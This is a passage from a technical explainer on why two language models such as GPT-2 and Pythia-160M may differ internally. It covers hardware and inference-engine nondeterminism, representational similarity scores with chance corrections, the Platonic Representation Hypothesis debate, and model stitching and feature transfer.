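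That conclusion is too strong, because the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent causes of variation add up, but their standard deviations don't. By that calculation, the GPU accounts for about 55% of the variance and the seeds for the other 45%. Even this split may be misleading, because sources of randomness in training don't simply add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that, in full-length training runs, varying just one of the starting weights, the data order and the random changes to the training images produced as much spread as varying all three.

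The same paper helps explain why. It describes pairs of short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one weight's starting value. The two networks in each pair gave different answers for 7.0–7.5% of the test images. The earlier in training the change came, the more the networks disagreed. A rounding difference is a change of this kind and can occur from the first update onwards, so it acts like another random seed.

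Srivastava and colleagues showed that this also happens between types of GPU. They trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types, using the same software version and seed, with deterministic settings on. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but the weights differed between types. They note that such models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions, though their measurements suggest the effect is often modest. Over ten pairs of models, the distance between the weights averaged 1.1 when only the GPU type changed and 133.2 when the data order changed. The distances between the outputs were 0.26 and 5.3, respectively.

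The same seed may produce different random numbers on different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues found that, for a given seed, the standard random-number function gave identical results on five types of GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. As the lists grew longer, first one type and then another produced different numbers. Two training runs can therefore log the same seed but make different random choices.

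Software can force a single type of GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but this is significantly slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies of this, including a 2021 study by Zhuang and colleagues of the randomness that training tools introduce. To get the same weights on different GPU types, Srivastava and colleagues trained in a 64-bit format and rounded the results to 32 bits. When a value was close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, they recorded which way it was rounded. A second trainer on a different GPU could then round those values the same way and reproduce the weights exactly. This method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the original trainer.

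If one kind of hardware consistently gives better models, the cause is probably a software fault, because rounding noise does not consistently favor one kind. In *Impact of GPU Uncertainty on the Training of Predictive Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Pietrowski, Gajda and colleagues reported that a network for predicting video frames learned far better on GPUs than on ordinary processors. They later retracted the paper because the gap disappeared when they rewrote the network in a different programming library, and they suspect a bug in the original one.

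### How chips decide which models exist

Hardware also affects models more slowly, by making some designs cheaper to build than others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argued that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. Chipmakers now optimise for transformers, which could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, an alternative that repeatedly refines a whole passage. Text diffusion might be better in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware.

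*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can in turn direct hardware design, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which creates a market for those chips.

The hardware lottery probably makes models more alike overall, since developers who buy similar chips have similar reasons to choose the same architecture. Models A and B are both transformers, and some of their resemblance may come from their developers using similar chips. If so, the resemblance is weak evidence that a transformer's way of processing text is the only good one.

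### Run time: the same weights in different software

An *inference engine* is software that loads a trained model and generates text with it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models through five popular engines and compared the results with those of a sixth, a widely used reference library. They kept the weights, prompts, GPU and 16-bit format the same, and every engine used greedy decoding and handled one request at a time.

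The largest difference came from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, it scored 78.5% with the reference library and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Its final answers differed on 27% of the problems. The success rate of attacks meant to trick this model into harmful answers varied by 8.9 points between engines. Most differences were much smaller. On GSM8K, three of the five models varied by less than half a point.

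Pape and colleagues then changed one feature of an engine at a time to find the causes. The table shows how each change affected the same model's accuracy, in percentage points. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Change | Engine | Kind of cause | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hidden start marker | Ollama | setting | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | setting | +11.7 | +1.5 |
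| Remove a hidden start marker | LMDeploy | setting | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| Stop reusing earlier calculations | Ollama | numerical | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Stop reusing earlier calculations | llama.cpp | numerical | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change how the engine breaks ties | LMDeploy | numerical | +0.1 | −3.5 |

The largest effects came from settings. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of every prompt, even when Pape and colleagues told it to use the prompt unchanged. It also lowered the scores of words that had already appeared, which probably hurts a model that must repeat numbers while working through a sum. The GSM8K gains from correcting each setting add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap. A team can correct such settings once it knows about them.

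The numerical effects were smaller and had no consistent direction. A 3.5-point change on GPQA is a net change of only seven questions. Some numerical changes altered individual answers without changing the total score. Pape and colleagues found no single layer that caused the drift, because small errors built up across the whole model.

Wrong settings explain much of the 16.6-point spread, so it is poor evidence that rounding changes a model's ability. The 8.9-point shift in the safety test is harder to interpret because Pape and colleagues did not break it down by cause. At least two of the engines added the hidden marker for this model, so settings may account for part of that shift too.

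The effects of settings can also be mistaken for hardware noise. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt for one Llama model contains the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that should have produced identical texts produced different ones, until they held the date constant. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 0.08% to 93.18% by changing only the output limit, from eight tokens to 1,024. He also scored one set of answers with three different rules for finding the final number, and got results from 54.6% to 90.4%.

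### Run time: the same software on different GPUs

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using identical software, greedy decoding and a fixed date in the prompt. Across four benchmarks, the output text differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems.

Changing the number format has a similar effect. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on the same GPU and found that 49–100% of prompts gave different texts. Other people's requests can also change the output, because engines process several requests together in a batch, and a GPU's result for one request can change with the size of the batch (*LLM-42*, 2026). In Cooper and colleagues' tests, up to 25% of comparisons on a single GPU differed because the engine had grouped the requests differently.

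These figures count any difference in the text, however small, and most of them don't change the score. When Pape and colleagues moved their GSM8K tests to another type of GPU, the scores with the reference library changed by less than half a point.

Using 32-bit arithmetic for the model's main calculations removes most of the differences in text. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of benchmark problems with different texts to at most 0.51%. They also built a version that adds the numbers in a fixed order on every GPU, which gave identical texts in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the texts differed for one problem out of more than a thousand.

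Zhu and colleagues argue that such exactness is unnecessary, because answers to multiple-choice medical questions rarely changed until the error passed a threshold. Cooper and colleagues found no threshold, and the number of changes fell only in proportion to the error. Both results can be right, because a multiple-choice answer usually depends on one decision, often with a clear winner, while a long text contains thousands of decisions, some of which are nearly ties.

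### Does the model think differently?

Rounding at run time can change a model's text a great deal, but probably changes its internal workings very little. The weights are the same, so the model has the same features and circuits, and each layer does the same calculation with a small error. In most of Pape and colleagues' comparisons, the engines and the reference library gave nearly the same probability to each chosen word until their texts split, with a typical difference in log-probability below 0.01.

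Once the outputs from two engines diverge, the model's activations can differ a lot because it is reading different words on each. A probe or steering vector from one engine should therefore work on another, although barely active features may switch on or off.

This conclusion is an inference from the small size of the errors, but Zhu and colleagues found that the errors grow rapidly with depth, so the last layers are the least stable. The conclusion also doesn't cover heavier compression, such as storing each weight in four bits, because that changes the weights. Small internal differences can still have serious results. One changed word could make a medical assistant recommend a different drug, even if the model's representations were nearly the same.

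### A test that separates the two cases

Suppose the team receives two copies of a model that should be identical but write different texts. The team can find out whether the weights differ by giving both copies the same fixed text. At each position, the model predicts the next word, but the software ignores the prediction and feeds in the next word of the fixed text, so both copies always read the same words. Zhu and colleagues used this approach to measure numerical error.

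The team should first print the list of tokens that each copy receives, to catch hidden markers and dates. It should then record the activations at every layer and divide the size of the difference between the copies by the size of the activations. In the two-unit example network, one input gave the activations (3, 4). If a second copy gives (3.001, 3.999), the relative difference is about 0.03%. Swapping the network's two units gives (4, 3), a difference of 28%, although the network still computes the same function. The test can therefore show whether two copies share their weights, but not whether two different models work in the same way.

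Next, the team should repeat the test with 32-bit arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that this made the typical effect of changing GPUs more than a thousand times smaller. The effect of a real difference in the weights would stay about the same size.

| What differs between the copies | Early layers | Later layers | After switching to 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rounding | tiny difference | small difference that grows with depth | shrinks by a factor of a thousand or more |
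| A hidden marker in the prompt | clear difference | clear difference | stays |
| Only the rule for choosing words | none | none | no change |
| The weights | depends on which weights differ | usually a clear difference | stays |

If an engine doesn't let users read activations, the team can compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each word of the fixed text. This comparison is less sensitive, but it still avoids the confusion of comparing two different texts.

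GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are small enough to run entirely in 32-bit precision, so the team can do all its comparisons that way, with the same engine, GPU type and batch size for both models. It should record these choices, because published work on either model may omit them. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 papers in which researchers ran language models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that came without code, only 36% named the engine. If the team can't reproduce a published result about GPT-2, it should check the engine's settings before looking for an explanation inside the model.

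## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Records of training, architecture and hardware show where GPT-2 and Pythia-160M could differ inside, but not how much they do. To measure the difference, the team runs the same texts through both models and compares the activations. Suppose the team uses 1,024 sentences and one layer from each model. Because the models split text into different tokens, the team averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence. This gives one table per model, with a row of 768 numbers for each sentence.

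The usual scores compare how each model arranges the sentences relative to one another. Comparing the tables column by column would reveal little, because unit 5 of GPT-2 has no connection with unit 5 of Pythia. To interpret a score, the team also needs the scores for two unrelated models, for the same model trained from two different seeds, and for untrained networks.

### Two scores

*Linear CKA* starts from pairs of units, one from each model. For each pair, subtract each unit's average over the inputs, multiply the two units' values on every input, and add up the products. The total is far from zero if the units rise and fall together, or if one rises whenever the other falls. Then square the totals for all pairs of units and add them up. Call the result S(A, B), and let S(A, A) and S(B, B) be the same quantity for a model paired with itself. The score is:

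CKA = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) · S(B, B))

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly two models' representations of the same inputs are arranged. For each model, make a table of how similar every input is to every other input. CKA equals the cosine of the angle between the two tables, which is 1 when they are proportional.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares shorter lists. For each input, find the *k* inputs closest to it in model A and the *k* closest in model B, and count how many are on both lists. The score is:

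overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

With *k* = 10, a common choice, an overlap of 0.3 means that on average three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree widely. Suppose two models process 100 news reports, 100 poems and 100 pieces of code. Model A places the three groups in tight clusters at equal intervals along a line in the order news, code, poems, and model B does the same in the order news, poems, code. If every text has the same neighbours within its group in both models, the overlap is 1 but CKA is only about 0.25. If both models instead put the groups in the same places but arrange the texts inside each group independently, CKA is close to 1 and the overlap is about 0.10, because a text's ten nearest neighbours in each model are roughly a random sample of the other 99 texts in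 its group.

### Which differences count

The two-unit network in the worked example had several versions that gave identical outputs but different hidden activations for the inputs *p*, *q* and *r*. The table gives similarity scores between three of them and the original. It also includes an older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted mix of A's units and the weighted mix of B's units that correlate best with each other, then the next-best pair, and averages the correlations.

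| Score | Changes it ignores | Rotated version | Doubled version | Smallest-weight version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map, including stretching one direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotations, reflections, shifts, and rescaling all activations by one factor | 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | the same, plus any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

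The smallest-weight version scores anything from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. All of these scores are valid because the measures treat different changes as harmless, so "A and B have similar representations" has no definite meaning until someone states which changes are allowed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes this point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Models with different widths and vocabularies could hardly ever converge if their representations had to match in exact distances, but convergence would be almost trivial on a small set of inputs if any invertible linear map were allowed.

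The CCA column contains only 1s because three inputs in a two-unit layer form a triangle, and stretching, shearing and shifting, which CCA ignores, can turn any triangle into any other. On three inputs, CCA therefore gives a perfect score to every pair of two-unit networks, whatever they compute. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA in 2019, pointed out more generally that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every pair of models the same score.

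The right score depends on what the team plans to do. If it plans to move a linear probe from A to B through a fitted linear map, stretching does no harm, so a score that penalises it is too strict. If it wants to reuse a tool that finds the stored examples closest to a new text, what matters most is whether the two models place the same examples close together.

### What two unrelated models score

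A raw score can be high for models with nothing in common. Suppose the activations of A and B are independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both layers have *d* units, and the team uses *n* inputs.

The products for a unit of A and a unit of B add up to a total that is zero on average but almost never exactly zero. Its square is about *n*. With *d*² such pairs, S(A, B) is about *d*²·*n*. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the equivalent of this step. For S(A, A), a unit paired with itself gives a total of about *n*, whose square is *n*², and there are *d* such units. The remaining pairs contribute roughly *d*²·*n* again. So for unrelated models:

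CKA ≈ *d*²·*n* / (*d*·*n*² + *d*²·*n*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, that is 4,096 / 5,120, or 0.8.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. Model B's *k* neighbours come from the *n* − 1 other inputs, so if the two representations are unrelated, each neighbour in A has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being a neighbour in B. For *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is about 0.01, regardless of the models' width.

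| Width of both layers | Inputs | Chance baseline, linear CKA | Chance baseline, overlap with *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

A CKA of 0.45 between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on 1,024 sentences could therefore be almost no evidence that their representations are similar. In real models, most of the variation lies along relatively few directions, which makes the baseline lower than the formula predicts, so the formula is more useful as a warning than for correcting scores.

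Width also inflates the scores of models that do agree. Suppose A and B share half of their variance, in a way that would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, the same arithmetic gives about 0.85, only 0.05 higher than the score for two unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, such a pair's measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the true agreement.

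### The best pair of layers

Two models with twelve layers each have 144 possible layer pairs, and nobody knows in advance which layers should match. Researchers therefore often compute the similarity score for every pair and report the highest. The highest of 144 scores is above a typical one even when the models are unrelated. If the pairs were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, at least one would pass it 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in practice, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

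A shuffling test corrects both problems. The team keeps A's table as it is and randomly reorders the rows of B's, so that A's activations for one sentence are next to B's activations for another. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. They then take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

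corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

In the example above, the raw score is 0.85 and τ is about 0.80, so the corrected score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value.

If the team reports the best layer pair, it must also pick the best pair in each shuffle. For each shuffle, it applies one reordering to all of B's layers, recomputes all 144 scores and keeps the highest, then sets the threshold from these highest scores. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best inflates the score again, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed with simulated models. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mutual nearest neighbours, so the full test would take a few seconds for these two models.

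The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If many sentences come from the same document, the team should shuffle them only within documents or move whole documents at a time.

### Untrained networks, new seeds and the choice of inputs

Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but not agreement that the networks had before training. Gröger and colleagues fed random noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and got a corrected CKA of zero. On real texts and pictures, however, even untrained networks agree more than chance would predict, because they keep similar inputs together. In Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić's tests, untrained language models from different families shared about 35% of their ten nearest neighbours. An overlap of 0.35 between two trained models, though far above chance, would therefore be weak evidence that training had made them alike.

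The realistic maximum is less than 1. Even Mutlu's matched pairs of digit classifiers had an average CKA of about 0.86. For Pythia-160M and GPT-2, the team can measure the maximum from the public runs with different seeds. Suppose untrained copies of A and B overlap by 0.35, A and B themselves by 0.45, and two seeds of B by 0.60. Then the score for A and B is 40% of the way from the untrained score to the score for two runs of the same model. Without the other two scores, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.45 was low or high.

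These numbers all depend on the inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared vision models on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With one photograph per class, pairs of models had an overlap of 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty per class, the same pairs had 0.73 to 0.82, because every model could fill its list of ten neighbours with other photographs from the same class. With only one per class, models have to agree on subtler resemblances to get a high overlap. The team should use the kind of texts that its findings about A concern, and the same set of texts for the two seeds and the untrained copies.

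### A test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for their hypothesis came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 10, using the pair of layers that matched best. If a language model placed two captions close together, a vision model would tend to place their pictures close together too. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

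The larger language models in this test are also wider, with widths up to eight times the number of inputs. Extended to unequal widths, the formula for unrelated models gives a chance CKA of 0.46 between a vision model of width 768 and a language model of width 1,024, and 0.62 when the language model's width is 8,192. CKA would therefore rise with model size even if the models' representations did not converge.

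Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied the shuffling correction to the best layer pair. For each score, they measured the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with the vision models. The table includes Procrustes distance, which measures the gap that remains after rotating one model's points as close as possible to the other's.

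| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs they represent close together, but not on a shared overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations among things. They found the same pattern with videos and their descriptions.

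Much of the evidence for convergence survives the correction. Huh and colleagues had relied on mutual nearest neighbours because, according to Koepke and colleagues, CKA had shown them only a weak trend, and the neighbour result was almost unchanged. Even with CKA, all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would allow after correction. The increase in CKA with model size largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained.

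Short captions also limited the measured agreement. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write longer captions for the same 1,024 pictures, and the corrected CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew to about 250 words. That is substantial agreement on overall geometry, but it doesn't show that larger models agree more.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

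Koepke and colleagues objected instead that, with only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. A caption about a vintage car might be closest to a caption about a lorry, and the corresponding pictures might be neighbours too, because the set contains nothing closer. Two models' nearest neighbours can then match even if the models don't represent the details of cars in the same way.

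They therefore kept the 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection in which each model could look for neighbours, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. The models were DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images alone, and OpenLLaMA, a text model. With *k* = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million, and with *k* = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In one illustration, the two models find good but different matches for the same query. The vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

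When they kept *k* at 1% of the items as the collection grew, the overlap stayed about the same. This pattern would arise if the vision and language models agreed only on 14 broad categories and their neighbours within each category were random. In that case, each category has about 73 of 1,024 items, so the overlap with *k* = 10 is about 0.14. Among 15 million items, each category has more than a million, and the overlap with *k* = 10 is practically zero. If *k* is 1% of the items, the overlap is about 0.14 for both collections. Koepke and colleagues likewise conclude from their data that the agreement that survives is coarse. They also consider the neighbourhoods that survive Gröger and colleagues' correction coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already 1% of the collection.

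An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance for a collection of that size, so the two models' representations must share something finer than 14 categories. But most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicates their clean-up had missed, such as a picture cropped a few pixels differently, so little of the overlap can come from agreement on real detail.

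Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the fall. The overlap still fell when they chose a new best layer pair at each collection size, and when they used larger models or different model families. Captions of about 500 words raised the overlap but did not stop it from falling. The harder test alone can't explain the drop between vision and language, because the overlap fell much less between models of the same kind. As the collection grew to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of the queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45%.

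The increase in agreement with capability also depends on the coarse measure. Among a million items, stronger language models still matched DINOv2 noticeably better when *k* was 1% of the items, but not when *k* was 10. Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 items and added newer language models, for a total of 55. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models stopped getting closer to DINOv2. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average would have. When they measured capability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday scenarios, the trend partly continued.

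A low neighbour overlap can reflect the number of captions per picture as well as a real disagreement between the models. Koepke and colleagues took a dataset with eleven captions for each picture and added the captions one at a time. The overlap fell, although the models stayed the same, because a caption's nearest neighbour was now often another caption for the same picture.

On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues also used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the rankings. The similarity between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA. CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions of variation, and in one typical pair the top three supplied 80% of its weight. The RSA score was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only those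 three directions, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agree on the weaker directions, so those directions aren't noise. Vision and language models appear to represent the world similarly in broad outline but differently in detail.

DINOv2 was trained without captions and OpenLLaMA without images, so their agreement on broad categories supports a modest form of the convergence hypothesis, though overlapping content on the internet would also produce some of that agreement. The stronger form, that models converge on one shared representation of reality, would need agreement in detail. Even then, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similar activations would not establish what those activations represent. For example, two models might both respond to horses in poor light the same way they respond to dogs, and their agreement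 wouldn't settle whether that response represents a dog.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* challenged the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. Mutual nearest neighbours considers only which items are close, while CKA uses numerical similarities among all items. The two scores could therefore differ because one measure is local and the other global, or because only CKA takes into account how close the items are.

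To separate them, the paper uses a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. The score compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items. It is the share of links that appear in both trees. With 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and two trees would share about two by chance.

On the same 204 pairs of models and after the same correction, the tree score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The paper concludes that relations converge at both scales.

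The tree partly reflects local structure, though, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The way the tree is constructed therefore partly explains a close match between the tree score and the neighbour score. The test also used the same 1,024 pictures and captions, so Koepke and colleagues' objection about coarse agreement applies to it too.

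The paper's evidence on distances is more informative. The paper keeps the links that two models share but gives a link less weight if its length differs between them, after adjusting for overall scale. A setting controls how strict this is. A link that is 20% longer in one model than in the other keeps 83% of its weight at the loosest setting, 16% at the next and almost none at the third. At these settings, the average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score fell to 83%, 35% and 6%.

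Some fall is inevitable when the test gets stricter, but the increase with model size also flattened, which is more important. Larger vision and language models agree more on which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues had found the same for close neighbours, using a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances. It showed no agreement between vision and language models after correction.

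### Two models that both read text

Comparisons between pairs of language models matter more to the team than those between vision and language, and they give strong evidence of shared structure. Koepke and colleagues gave the same long captions to language models from different families. The models ranked the distances between captions very similarly, with RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on the captions of Wikipedia pictures. Six models still scored 0.94 to 0.98 within single ImageNet classes, where the descriptions are most alike.

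The short original captions gave a lower score, 0.75 for a pair from different families. Koepke and colleagues attribute this to the noisy captions, since the same models agreed on better ones. This suggests testing GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on passages of at least a few sentences, and separately on short texts if the team's tools have to handle those. Both models are far smaller than the ones in these comparisons, and the smallest Pythia models' predictions are about as far apart at the end of training as at the start, so the high scores may not apply to GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

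Two models can also have high overall agreement on rankings and still differ on many individual queries. Even the two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which come from the same family, had different nearest neighbours for about 40% of the queries. If the team has explained some of GPT-2's answers by finding the stored example closest to each input, the closest example in Pythia will probably be different in many cases, even where the overall scores are high.

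## Translating features from one model to another

A similarity score measures how much GPT-2 and Pythia-160M agree, but it doesn't let the team reuse one model's tools on the other. Those tools are a probe, a labelled list of features, and a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To reuse them, the team has to translate between the two models' activations. Some methods need only a map from one layer to another. Others rely on the much stronger assumption that both models build their activations from a common set of features.

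### Joining two models with a map

*Stitching* joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small map, which converts the first model's activations into input for the second. Researchers train only the map and leave both models' weights unchanged. If the joined model performs about as well as the second model alone, the second model can use the first one's activations once the map has converted them.

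Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later used it to compare networks that had the same architecture but different seeds or training, and *Model Stitching* extended it to layers of different shapes, which lets researchers join different architectures. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the kind of agreement that CKA measures, limits how large a stitched model's error can be. The paper also suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control. If that works nearly as well, the stitching map is doing the task by itself.

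The result depends on how researchers train the map. They can train it so that the joined model gives the right answers, or the same answers as the second model. They can also ignore the answers and fit the map's output to the activations the second model would have had at that layer.

The two-unit network from the worked example shows how much this choice matters. Its smallest-weight version represents the inputs *p*, *q* and *r* with the single values 2.23, 1.49 and 3.72. A map can multiply these values by 2.69 and place them in the second unit of the original network, with a zero in the first. The original's second layer then receives (0, 6), (0, 4) and (0, 10) and outputs the correct answers, 6, 4 and 10. But the original network's own activations for these inputs are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). These points don't lie on a line, so no linear map can produce them from single values. A map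 fitted to the activations would therefore have left an error, revealing that the two networks represent the inputs differently even though their answers match.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that both kinds of map can misjudge how similar two models are. Maps trained on answers can overstate the similarity, because they can exploit irregularities in how the second model reaches its decisions. Maps fitted to activations can understate it, because they include differences that don't affect the second model's later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the map so that every layer from the join to the last one before the output behaves as it does in the second model alone.

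### When a successful stitch misleads

Stitching can succeed even when the models hold very different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and stitched models trained for entirely different tasks, on different kinds of data, into image classifiers trained on MNIST or ImageNet. Random noise also worked, as long as it was clustered.

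The likely reason is that a classifier's later layers need very little information from the earlier ones. If the noise forms ten clusters, one for each digit, a map can send each cluster to where the digit classifier represents that digit. The joined model will then give the right answer without any information about strokes or shapes, so its accuracy shows only that the first model separates the classes.

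*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues in response to this result that ordinary stitching doesn't test what each model ignores in its input. One image classifier might recognise a cow by its outline and ignore the background, while another relies on the grass. Both would separate cows from other animals in ordinary photographs, so a stitch between them can work.

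The warning probably applies less strongly to language models. They choose each token from tens of thousands of options, so a stitch between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M has to preserve much more information than one for a task with ten labels. The team should still test the stitch on texts where the two models could be using different cues, such as McCoy and colleagues' pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning.

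### Moving a probe or a steering vector through the map

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between the *residual streams* of language models of different sizes. A residual stream is the running list of numbers that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Probes and steering vectors moved between models with these maps performed about as well as ones made for the receiving model. The maps could also move whole sparse autoencoders from a small model to a larger one, and starting from a transferred autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one on the larger model.

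Chen and colleagues found that features for meaning and features for structure differed noticeably in how well they transferred, though certain classes of features with a clear function kept their roles. A single average score for the map would hide these differences, so the team should check each tool separately.

The direction of the map depends on the tool. A probe made for GPT-2 takes GPT-2's activations as input, so the team needs a map from Pythia to GPT-2 and runs the probe on the result. A steering vector made for GPT-2 has to be added to Pythia's activations, so the team needs a map from GPT-2 to Pythia. The team should apply only the linear part of that map, without the shift, because a steering vector is a change in the activations rather than a position.

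In the two-unit example, adding 1 to the first unit has only half as much effect in the doubled version as in the original. The map between the two versions changes this steering vector from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which restores the full effect.

In 2023, Moschella and colleagues proposed a method that needs no trained map. They choose a set of *anchor* inputs and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With *p* and *q* as anchors, the description of *r* is (0.6, 0.8) in both the original network and its rotated version, but (0.83, 0.55) in the doubled version. These *relative representations* are identical if two models differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale. Two language models with identical predictions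 can also differ by a stretch, as the doubled version does, so their relative representations may not match exactly.

### Breaking activations into features

A map translates a whole list of activations without identifying the features that the two models have in common. To list features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on each model. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number for the strength of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

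*z* = σ(W_enc·*h* + b_enc)

*ĥ* = W_dec·*z* + b_dec

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The common *TopK* design keeps only the *k* largest. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activations *ĥ* are a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed shift. Training adjusts both matrices to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. The *explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures.

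A dictionary for GPT-2 might have 16,384 features for a layer of 768 numbers. A small dictionary for the two-unit network could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It represents *p* as 3 times the first direction, *q* as 4 times the second, and *r* as 5 times the third, so each input needs only one feature. A dictionary without the third direction would need two features for *r*. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, and the network doesn't determine whether *r* is one feature or two.

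### One model, two dictionaries

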